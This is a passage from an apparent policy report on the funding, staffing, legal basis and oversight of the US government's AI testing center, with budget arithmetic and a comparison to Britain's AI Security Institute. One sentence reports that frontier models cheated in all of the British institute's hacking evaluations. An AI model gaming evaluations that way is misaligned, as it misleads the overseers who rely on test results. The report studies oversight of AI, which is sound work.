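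Lutnick's letter applied to one company, whereas a stated penalty applies to every company that breaks the same rule. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would be a fair reason for different treatment if officials had measured all the models the same way. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether they had. The letter's twelve questions also covered what evidence the Commerce Department had used and who decided when access could resume. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell favoritism from sound judgment. The Pentagon dispute increased suspicion, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls.

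The legal safeguards also differ. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must prove a violation in court before a developer pays a fine. Under the export letter, Anthropic had to suspend access to its products before it could argue about the law. Even a successful lawsuit may come late, since Anthropic needed six months to win its case over the purchasing ban. Customers are also affected, though they have no say. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every internal tool that might call the banned models.

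Discretionary pressure can be far more powerful than a fine. Fable was offline for about 18 days. For the illustrative developer in the earlier deterrence example, losing a product that brings in 5% of $50 billion a year for that long would cost about $123 million, over 120 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Officials also acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, faster than any legislature could have written a rule. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as they believed, that speed would have been very valuable.

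But deterrence works best when companies know what to avoid, and the June controls set no standard for an unacceptable jailbreak. One person told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House", which describes obedience to officials more than attention to safety. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry soon longed for Biden-style regulation.

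Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards for any such power. Such a statute could still allow emergency orders while requiring officials to give reasons and a court to review them quickly. Currently, another Commerce Secretary could receive the same warning about a different company and do nothing, without having to explain why.

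## Following the money from Congress to the testing center

The center needs money for staff and computing to test the models that companies offer, and Congress approves that money one year at a time as part of NIST's budget. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. A statement accompanying the act set aside "up to" $10 million of that for the center, so NIST could legally have spent far less on it.

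### Who handles the money at each step

Congress funds the government through twelve regular appropriations bills. The one for Commerce, Justice and Science funds NIST, the FBI and NASA.

| Step | Who decides | What can happen to the center's share |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | NIST, the Commerce Department, then the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Any of them can shrink it before Congress sees it |
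| House and Senate bills | The appropriations committees, then each chamber | Members can cut NIST's total, which squeezes the center without naming it |
| Report language | Committee members and their staff | They can suggest a minimum, a maximum or no figure |
| Final act | Both chambers and the president | They can pass it months late or put a stopgap in its place |
| Release of the money | OMB | It can pay out in installments or attach conditions |
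| Spending plan | NIST and the department, with White House review | They divide NIST's total among its programs |
| Spending during the year | NIST and the department | They can move money to other work, within limits |

According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), officials were already preparing the fiscal 2028 budget request by June 2026, more than 15 months before that fiscal year begins in October 2027. They were planning the center's work for a period when developers will be selling models that had not yet been trained.

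OMB releases the money through a process called apportionment, which gives White House officials a good deal of control after Congress has voted. An agency that spends more than OMB has released breaks the law, even if Congress appropriated the full amount. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits OMB's use of this power to block spending. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation has to ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress doesn't agree within 45 days of session.

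That protection applies to NIST's total funding more than to the center's. If officials spent $2 million on the center and the other $8 million on different research in the same NIST account, they would have withheld nothing from NIST, so the 1974 act would probably not help. Unlike many agencies' funds, NIST's research money does not expire if it is left over in September, because the 2027 House bill, like earlier acts, makes it "available until expended".

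### How far report language binds

An appropriations act is law, but the committee reports and the joint explanatory statement that accompany it are not. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered the Indian Health Service's decision to end a health program for disabled Native American children. Congress had discussed the program in committee documents but funded the service with a single lump sum. The Court held that the service could redirect the money and that judges could not review its choice.

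Congress can require an agency to spend money on a specific purpose. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), a spending bill for fiscal 2027, requires that "not less than $16,400,000" go to enforcing trade duties against China. It also gives $175 million to the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program for small manufacturers that the administration wanted to abolish. Another provision sets aside about $275 million of NIST's research money for local projects and refers to a table in the committee's report that lists the amount for each. Because the bill itself refers to the table, those amounts would become legally binding, and NIST could not transfer the money to anything else.

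The bill's paragraphs on NIST mention neither artificial intelligence nor the center. If the bill passed unchanged, local projects would have stronger legal protection than the government's main AI testing program.

Agencies still usually follow report language, because the committees that write it also write the next year's budget. For fiscal 2026, the committees directed agencies to follow the explanatory statement and to get approval before cutting or moving money from any program it listed, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. An agency must notify the committees where the act requires it, but can legally proceed over their objection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give part of itself a veto over executive decisions.

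Recent versions of the acts themselves require an agency to notify both committees 15 days before it cuts a program by 10%, or increases one by $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less. To apply this rule, the committees need to know how much each program was supposed to receive. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers other agencies, any item with a dollar amount in an act or report counts as a program, and each agency sends a plan within 45 days that sets the baseline for later changes.

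The plan mostly repeats what Congress decided for programs with a fixed amount, but officials have more room when the amount is "up to" a limit. If NIST's plan gave the center $6 million, the committees could complain, but that amount is within "up to $10 million", and the committees would measure later cuts from $6 million.

### "Up to" and "no less than" in fiscal 2026

The 2026 explanatory statement provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center.

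Three ways of spending the money show the difference:

- If NIST spent $55 million on AI and none of it on the center, it would comply with both phrases.
- If it spent $55 million on AI, including $15 million on the center, it would exceed the maximum.
- If it spent $40 million on AI, including $10 million on the center, it would fall short of the minimum.

The words "up to" give the center no claim on the full amount, so a NIST director could close it and still comply with the statement, but could not expand it by half. The committees may not have intended this. Drafters often use "up to" for a new program because they don't know how fast it can hire, and unspent money can then go to related work.

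People who want the center to have more money sometimes miss that $10 million is the maximum it can get, and that officials can choose to give it less. In April 2026 ARI, with a coalition that included Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, told House appropriators that Congress had provided $55 million for AI research "with $10 million allocated" to the center.

NIST's own budget figures suggest that they did, and slightly more. Gates and Szakal put the center's existing budget at $11.0 million, and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts NIST's AI total at $56 million. Each is $1 million above the corresponding figure in the explanatory statement, so the same $1 million may account for both differences. NIST may be counting costs that the committees left out, or it may have exceeded the maximum,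 which it could legally do.

The center can receive up to $10 million, about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion. That total includes $663 million for projects and buildings that individual members of Congress requested for particular places, so it is a poor measure of what NIST can spend on research. The center's maximum is about 1.2% of the $843.9 million that NIST's laboratory programs received.

### The center's funding since 2024

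The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, before Congress had voted any money for it. In March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, Congress's explanatory statement for that year's spending allowed up to $10 million to establish the institute.

| Fiscal year and stage | NIST total | Amount for the center |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, final | $1,460 million | Up to $10 million |
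| 2025, final | $1,157 million | No new amount |
| 2026, final | $1,847 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027, request | $854 million | $27 million or $28 million |
| 2027, House committee | $1,300 million | None in the bill's NIST paragraphs |
| 2027, Senate committee | $1,100 million | None in the committee's summary |
| 2027, final | Not yet passed | Not yet passed |

For fiscal year 2025, Biden requested about $48 million more for NIST's work on AI, including the institute. Congress never finished the regular appropriations bills for that year. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, a law that keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level, and NIST did not get the increase.

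Local projects account for almost all of the large swings in NIST's total funding. The total fell in 2025 because the continuing resolution left these projects out, and they account for most of the 60% rise in 2026. While the total rose in 2026, funding for the laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, a cut of 1.6% before inflation. The center's maximum funding was the same in 2026 as in 2024.

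The president and Congress also began further apart on NIST's 2026 funding than the final total suggests. Trump had asked for about $757 million for NIST's research account, according to Federal Budget IQ, and the final act provided $1.25 billion. The Senate committee had voted 19–10 in July 2025 for $1.6 billion for NIST as a whole, according to *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025).

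In its 2027 request, the administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory money by 14% while more than doubling the budget of NIST's testing center. The House Science Committee's briefing puts the center's new total at $27 million, while NIST's slides put it at $28 million. The briefing adds $16.053 million to the existing $11 million. NIST seems to include another $0.947 million that the briefing lists as adjustments to the current budget.

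The administration asked Congress for the increase in April 2026, two months before officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports. About $11 million of it would go to evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also fund 34 new AI positions.

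House appropriators gave NIST more overall than the president requested, mainly by keeping the manufacturing program and adding local projects. But for research outside those projects, the bill provides $725 million, which is $119 million below the 2026 level and $4 million below the request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. If the center still received $28 million, NIST's other laboratory programs would have to shrink by about 16%. The NIST director would then face strong pressure from every other laboratory to give the center less.

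The Senate committee's draft would give NIST $1.1 billion. It is more likely to protect the laboratories if that total includes few local projects, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the draft, does not break down the sum. Readers can look for the center's share in the report language accompanying each bill, where Congress has put it before. The verb and the words before the number also matter, because "up to $28 million" would guarantee the center less than "no less than $15 million" would.

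### Orders that assign work without money

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies several tasks in June 2026, eight months into the fiscal year, but no money to carry them out. Under the Constitution, officials can draw money from the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it, which is why the order includes a clause making it subject to the availability of appropriations.

An agency with a new task and no new money can put off other work, ask another agency to pay for a service, or do the task slowly. It can also ask Congress for money, but a request made in June would normally have to wait for the next year's bill at the earliest. The order made NIST a consultant on the testing framework, and each hour its staff spent advising the Treasury and the NSA was an hour Congress had already funded for other work. The order may still have changed what the government did, since a president can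 decide which of an agency's lawful tasks come first.

The Antideficiency Act sets the outer limit. Under this law, which dates from the nineteenth century, federal officials may not:

- spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or more than OMB has released;
- sign a contract before there is an appropriation to pay for it, unless another law allows it;
- accept unpaid work, except in emergencies that threaten life or property or where another law permits it.

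A separate law requires agencies to spend appropriations only on the purposes for which Congress made them. Suppose the center had $1 million left in August and the White House wanted it to rent $3 million of computing for an urgent test. The president's order alone would not allow the responsible official to sign the contract. NIST would first have to find another $2 million in an account that could lawfully pay for the test, and might have to notify the committees and wait 15 days.

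An official who knowingly and willfully breaks the Antideficiency Act can face a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. Nobody is known to have gone to prison for it, but officials take the law seriously, partly because agencies must report violations to the president and Congress and can suspend or dismiss the people responsible. Federal law makes it an offense for a NIST employee to overspend on a safety test, but not for a company to refuse the test.

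### Shutdowns, stopgaps and late plans

Trapnell explains that when an appropriation runs out before Congress replaces it, agencies must suspend nonessential operations. Staff who protect life or property keep working, and others go home. An agency with money left from earlier years may be able to keep some projects going, which could help NIST because its research money does not expire.

The longest shutdown in American history began on October 1, 2025 and lasted 43 days. Federal employees received back pay afterward, so the government paid for most of the labor it had not used. NIST does not appear to have published how many of the center's staff it sent home or which tests they missed. The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 22 days, from the model's release to its return to the market. If the model had come out at the start of a 43-day shutdown, the center might have been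 closed for the entire dispute.

A continuing resolution then funded NIST into January 2026. Congressional leaders released the final bill on January 5, the House passed it 397–28 and the Senate 82–15, and Trump signed it on January 23, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, a budget newsletter. By then 114 days of the fiscal year had passed.

Agencies had another 45 days, until March 9, to send Congress their spending plans. By then, 44% of the fiscal year was over. A timeline in NIST's June 16 slides includes a stage labeled "FY 2026 Spend Plan under Executive Branch review" but does not show when the review ended. If the plan was still under review on June 16, it was more than three months late, and the committees had no agreed baseline for judging whether NIST had moved money toward or away from the center.

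NIST could spend money during such a review, but a manager who doesn't know the year's final budget has good reason to delay a permanent hire or a large computing contract. A manager who gets the full budget in March and wants to use it by September has to fit a year's hiring and purchasing into about six months, which can make it hard to spend the money well. NIST's carryover authority reduces that pressure by letting the center keep unspent money past September, but appropriators may see that money as a sign that the program needs less.

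Two more funding lapses occurred in early 2026, but neither should have affected NIST's appropriation. The first, which was brief and ended on February 3, affected agencies whose bills Congress had not passed, and NIST's had become law on January 23. The second, from February 14 to April 30, covered only the Department of Homeland Security, though it could have affected AI testing indirectly because that department includes CISA.

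Stopgaps do less visible damage than shutdowns. They usually hold an account at its old level and bar agencies from starting new activities. For the center, that means planning for $11 million a year while the president has asked for $28 million. Over the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, 2026, the difference is about $3.4 million:

($28 million − $11 million) × 72/365 ≈ $3.4 million

This is only an estimate of the delay, since Congress may never approve the increase. NIST could give the center more during a stopgap by taking money from other laboratory programs, within the limits on moving funds. But few directors would hire dozens of people with that money when the final act might not cover their salaries.

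### Where fiscal 2027 stands

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a regular appropriation for NIST. Both parties had wanted to avoid another long shutdown, so Congress started work on a stopgap early. The House passed one 220–205 in July, the Senate rewrote it and passed it 90–6 in August, and the House accepted the new version 370–48 on September 1, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). The stopgap funds NIST through December 11.

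The regular bill has moved slowly. The House committee reported its version on May 15. The Senate committee published its text on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) described this as the end of "a long delay". The two committees still have to agree on NIST's total before anyone can settle the center's.

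On December 7, four days before the deadline, Senate leaders still wanted to combine the stopgap with the defense policy bill, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026). The next day, House appropriators introduced a stopgap that would last until March 19, 2027 (Smith, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed it by the end of that day. If Congress passes nothing by Friday night, NIST's funding lapses on Saturday, December 12.

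The new bill contains full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). It does not include the bill that funds NIST, so even if it passes, the center will probably not learn its budget until at least March, 170 days into the fiscal year. By then the center would have received about $5.1 million at the current rate, compared with $13 million under the president's request.

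The delay also pushes NIST's decision past the end of the current Congress in January. The House bill and the Senate draft will expire then, and members of the new Congress will have to introduce a bill again. They can start from the existing texts but don't have to keep the same amounts.

### Why elected members vote on the money every year

The best argument for annual appropriations is that they make an agency answer to people voters can remove. This matters more for the center than for most programs because Congress has never passed a law creating it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved such a bill in June 2026. Until one passes, the annual funding decision is Congress's most regular say over what the center does.

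Members can use that decision to change policy as well as spending. The September stopgap, for example, blocked OMB from implementing a proposed rule on federal grants that critics thought would let politics decide who received research money. Congress could also use funding to influence AI testing, by withholding some of NIST's money until the center resumed publishing its results or by forbidding the department to spend it on purposes members disliked. When the House Appropriations Committee announced its December bill, it linked this work to "Article I responsibilities", the powers the Constitution gives Congress.

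Annual votes also make it easier to correct mistakes. The center's methods may turn out to be poor, or another agency may do the work better. A program with ten years of guaranteed money could survive long after members of Congress had lost confidence in it. The developers whose products the center tests also have an interest in seeing it justify its budget in public.

In practice, members have examined the center much less closely than this argument assumes. In 2025 they extended the previous year's funding without making a new decision. In 2026 they voted on a bill of about $78 billion, of which the center could receive at most about one dollar in 7,800. Members who thought the center too weak or too intrusive had no separate vote on it, and would hardly have opposed funding for the FBI and NASA over it. The appropriators and their staff, who write the explanatory statement, have far more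 influence over the center than most members do.

The executive branch can also weaken the control Congress has over spending. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress that science agencies have delayed, redirected or failed to spend money. The foundation campaigns for research funding, but the Senate drafts support its account, since they would tighten the rules on spending plans and on notifying the committees. Members would then learn sooner that money had gone elsewhere, but the rules alone would not move it back.

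Yearly funding makes it harder for the center to hire, plan and stay independent, however well Congress uses its control. A researcher choosing between the center and a developer has to consider whether the government job will be funded in the spring. Evaluators who want to spend two years building a difficult test cannot be sure of keeping the team together. Staff may also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the few officials and committee members they depend on for next year's money, and nobody outside the center would be able to tell.

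Congress could fix some of these problems while still voting every year, by finishing by October 1 and setting a minimum for the center in the text of the act. Since 2024, lateness and loose wording appear to have done more harm to the center than sudden cuts, because the amount Congress suggested for it has stayed at $10 million. Over the same period, the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five.

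## Judging what a budget can buy

With a budget of about $10 million a year, the testing center can afford roughly 22 employees and $680,000 of computing. Both estimates depend on assumptions about the cost of employing a government researcher.

### From $10 million to people

IFP, a think tank that works on science and technology policy, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the ceiling of the main federal pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of running a NIST laboratory. It then adds 10% for further overhead. On top of that subtotal, it allows 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore accounts for:

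$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

Dividing $10 million by that figure gives 22 employees.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 22 employees at $350,000 | $7.70 million |
| Further overhead | $0.77 million |
| Contracts and grants | $0.85 million |
| Computing | $0.68 million |

IFP expects one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so 19 or 20 of the 22 would do technical work.

The result is close to the center's reported size. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, counted 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026. Other budgets imply somewhat different costs per person. The White House science office has $8 million and 33 positions, according to the House Science Committee (2026), or about $242,000 per position. The office runs no model tests, but at that cost per person, the same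 formula would give the center 32 people. The administration's 2027 request implies a higher cost. It includes about $17 million for the center and 34 new AI positions, or $500,000 per position if all of them go to the center. At that rate, $10 million pays for 20 people.

In July 2024 the center also received $10 million from a government fund for modernizing technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described the money as support for the institute's growth. IFP treats it as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and so puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, enough for 33 people. By that account, the extra money ended in September 2026, and the center began fiscal 2027 with less than it had the year before.

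### From computing to tests

AI agents are expensive to test because they take many steps on each task, reading files, running commands and retrying after failures. The center has not published what its tests cost, but researchers have published the cost of running agents on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports average costs from $13 for a scientific programming benchmark to more than $450 for a web browsing one. The researchers skipped one expensive model on the browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost up to $2,829. For software tasks, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for one pass.

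| Cost of one pass | Passes that $680,000 would buy |
|---|---|
| $13 | About 52,000 |
| $450 | About 1,500 |
| $2,829 | About 240 |
| $20,000 | 34 |

Testing a model properly takes many passes. If evaluators run ten benchmarks five times each to see how much the scores vary, they need 50 passes per model. At $450 a pass, the computing for one model costs $22,500, and the center could cover 30 models a year. At $2,829 a pass, it costs about $141,000, and the center could cover only four. The center's actual pace of about two evaluations a month fits the lower price, unless developers bore part of the cost.

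Staff time also limits the number of evaluations. If ten of the technical staff ran evaluations and the rest built new tests and wrote guidelines, each of 24 evaluations a year would get five months of one person's work. Some of that time goes to reading. IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem or the question was faulty.

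*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running one well-known programming benchmark had stayed roughly constant even as the price of a given level of performance fell. It also found that some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

A tester can save money by stopping each attempt early, but this makes the scores misleading. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, varied how many tokens an agent could use on each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

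The study's hacking data covered 78 tasks. If an agent used its whole token allowance on every task, at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one pass through the tasks would cost $975 under the lower limit and $19,500 under the higher one. An evaluator with $680,000 could afford nearly 700 passes at the lower limit or 34 at the higher one. The lower limit would produce more reports, but they would make the models look much less dangerous than they are.

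Secure facilities cost even more. The center's agreements allow classified testing, but Salvador and colleagues describe a severe shortage of AI chips on classified networks. In 2025 US Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips, and its chief data officer knew of no comparable capacity on the Pentagon's classified networks. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips alone would cost $840,000, more than the center's estimated annual computing budget. The center presumably uses other agencies' secure facilities, though it has not said so publicly.

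### Seventeen tasks

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Divided equally, $10 million comes to about $588,000 per task, which pays for 1.3 employees and $40,000 of computing. The computing money covers 14 passes of the $2,829 test.

The tasks differ too much in size for the money to be divided equally. Salvador and colleagues list 15, including helping to organize an AI hackathon and evaluating frontier systems for national security risks. Others include standards for secure data centers, help with collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects, and two meetings a year on good testing practice.

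IFP estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do all of the work. That includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for tracking AI progress and running the evaluations. The rest would go to the remaining tasks, support staff, contracts and computing. A minimal version that skipped the hackathons and much of the work with industry and foreign governments would cost $26 million, and the center's current budget covers well under half of that. IFP is campaigning for a larger center, but it published its salary and computing assumptions, and they fit the center's real size, based on the staffing estimate above.

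Because of the shortfall, somebody has to decide which tasks to neglect, and no public document records those choices. The shortfall does not put the center in breach of any law because, as IFP points out, the Action Plan's recommendations do not bind agencies.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which also relies on developers' consent, is the nearest comparison. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart. Transformer gives a smaller gap, almost six to one, because it counts the modernization loan, which brings the American figure to $15 million. Salvador and colleagues total each government's commitments over several years and find a gap of more than ten to one.

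| | American center | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or $15 million in 2026 with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | 20 to 30 full-time employees | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Computing | No published figure | Priority access to national facilities worth over £1.5 billion |
| Grants to outside researchers | No published figure | More than £15 million |
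| Head in autumn 2026 | Acting | Interim |

In July 2026, the two bodies' published output was closer than their budgets would suggest. The American center released its assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint study with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The joint study found, as Khanna told the Commerce Secretary, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. UK AISI lists at least three other publications that month, one of which found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

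The larger difference was in subject. Both American publications assessed Chinese models, while one of the British ones reported that frontier models had cheated in all of the institute's hacking evaluations. Transformer also noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and mentioned none found by CAISI.

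These comparisons are weak evidence of quality. Developers choose which findings to mention, and CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified form. The sample is also small, covering a single month just after officials had told the center to pause its public reports.

The budgets don't measure the two governments' total efforts. The NSA and the Energy Department also test models, and their spending on it is not public. Some of Britain's £66 million pays for research the American center has not been told to do, such as work on how AI might weaken people's control over their own decisions. The £1.5 billion is the value of facilities that the institute shares with other users, so it should not be added to the yearly budget. Even a perfect comparison of budgets could not show that money explains the difference between the two bodies, because the British institute also has better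 political connections, including a chief technology officer who advises the prime minister.

### How a small budget shapes the work

Pay is the best-documented difficulty. Salaries for most federal technical staff are capped at $195,200, and their total pay with bonuses at $250,600. Salvador and colleagues put median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000. Recruits from AI companies may also have to sell most of their shares in the industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged the problem at a House hearing in July. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants talented people to come for "tours of duty".

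Federal pay rules set these ceilings, so a larger appropriation would let the center hire more people but not pay most of them more. IFP notes that NIST can exceed the usual salary ceiling for some senior researchers. Nobody has published how many candidates turned the center down over pay. It has still attracted some well-known specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

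The center also looks for people it does not have to hire permanently. In December 2025 it invited applications from guest researchers and nonprofit collaborators as well as federal employees. By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed each of the center's six teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gave no explanation. Lack of money is a plausible reason, since September 30 was the last day of the fiscal year, but the center also had no permanent director to approve new staff.

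The center's dependence on developers is partly documented. Developers control access to their unreleased models, and Anthropic's concessions of June 2026 included staff and computing power for government testing. For models with public weights, the center depends on commercial computing. According to MeriTalk, NIST has asked companies whether they could host and run such models for its evaluations. The claim that this help makes evaluators gentler is only an inference, and there is no public case of them softening a finding to keep a developer's goodwill. The risk is still real, because a team with $680,000 for computing would miss a large donation if it were withdrawn.

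Money explains less of the center's narrow focus. Its teams cover chemical and biological risks, hacking, the security of agents, general capabilities, real-world use and partnerships. The British institute also studies whether models pursue their developers' aims, whether people can control models that don't, and whether models could copy themselves. A team of 22 could hardly cover all of that, but the center's mandate already steered it toward "demonstrable risks". The lack of tests for Chinese propaganda is even harder to blame on the budget, since the Action Plan called for them.

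### Three directors and a second chain of command

The center's staff have had reason to doubt their job security since early 2025. In February, Axios (2025) reported that the new administration was including the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, most of whom were in their first year. Fortune (2025) warned that the firings could destroy the institute, because most of its staff were that new. The institute survived, but no official count of the people who left appears to be public.

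In April 2026, Collin Burns lost the director's job within days. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove him, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted three months. The department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and did not explain the circumstances to CyberScoop, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out as well.

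NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the American center's acting head since then, while also running the rest of NIST. The center's problem is turnover, as it has had three heads within about four months. Having an acting head need not harm a testing body, and the British institute has had an interim director since September 2025.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked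 the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The center still formally answered to NIST's director.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the change expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

There is evidence for both views. The center needed more influence. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company's models offline in June, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Officials working in the White House might be heard sooner. On the other hand, the administration had already stopped the center's public reports in June, when its staff still worked entirely under the Commerce Department. The center never had legal independence,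 and the move mainly removes the managers between its evaluators and the president's advisers.

There is less reason to expect more money. The White House science office has only $8 million itself, and the administration requested no increase for 2027. Any large sum for the center would still have to come from Congress. Kratsios could argue for it, and he told the House in July that the center could use more resources, but that was before the planned move became public. So was the administration's request in April for $28 million for the center.

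### Whether money is the main constraint

People with different politics agree that the center needs more money. Salvador and colleagues want $50 million to $100 million a year, a range that includes IFP's figure of $84 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the July hearing that the center would eventually need about $100 million a year. These estimates are persuasive about how much work there is. A staff of 22 cannot complete the center's 17 tasks, and Salvador and colleagues report that the center's size limits its ability to answer requests from other agencies, including the intelligence services.

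Several of the center's problems in 2026 had causes other than a lack of money. Officials told evaluators not to publish reports on testing they had already done, so the results did not reach the people who needed them. Removing Burns saved no money. A large budget also does not guarantee access to models. CISA spends billions of dollars a year, yet IFP reports that the agency still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release.

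Funding therefore probably has the most effect on how many models the center can test and how thoroughly. It has much less effect on which models developers offer, who sees the results and whether anyone acts on them.

### What ten times the money would change

With $100 million, the same formula gives 220 employees and $6.8 million for computing. Each of the seventeen tasks would have 13 people instead of one or two. The center could afford hundreds of the expensive passes that show what a model can do with a large token allowance, and could turn down computing power from the companies it examines. Losing one specialist would no longer threaten a whole program. Reaching that staff size would take years, because the center would have to hire about 200 people at federal salaries.

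A tenfold increase in testing capacity could produce a much smaller increase in the number of models tested. Suppose developers finish 50 important models in a year and offer 30 to the center, which can now test 12 thoroughly. With ten times the capacity it could test 120, but only 30 are available, so the number tested rises by a factor of 2.5. The 20 models that developers kept back remain untested. If officials also withhold every result, the public learns nothing from the tests under either budget, although the developers and some officials would learn more under the larger one.

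Extra money would be most useful for testing open-weight models, which the center can do without anyone's permission. It could retrain the models to remove their refusals, which it chose not to do with GLM-5.2, and measure the capabilities a determined attacker would get. But the British study suggests that the leading open models are several months behind the closed ones at hacking, so evaluators who want to see the newest capabilities before release still have to ask the developer for access.

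A better-funded American center might get early access to more models. Companies give the British institute early access although it has no power to demand it, and one likely reason is that its staff find flaws the companies want to fix. More funding would help most with developers that already want to know about their models' problems, and least with one that expects the results to delay a profitable release.

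Publishing hardly depends on the budget. In his June letter, Senator Budd asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", and officials could agree to that without waiting for an appropriation.

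## Choosing a repair: statutes, fees and longer funding

Apart from publishing, fixing most of the testing center's weaknesses requires an act of Congress. By early December 2026, members had proposed fixes for several, but none had become law. These proposals and the unfinished spending bills expire with the current Congress in January, and Democrats will control the next one.

### Writing the center into law

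The repair with the broadest support is to establish the center by statute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this and rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported. If the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary could not close the center without another act of Congress.

Under the bill, developers could still refuse tests, and a president could still choose an incapable director or ignore a capable one. Creating a legal basis costs almost nothing, which may help explain why nobody on the committee voted against the bill. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since.

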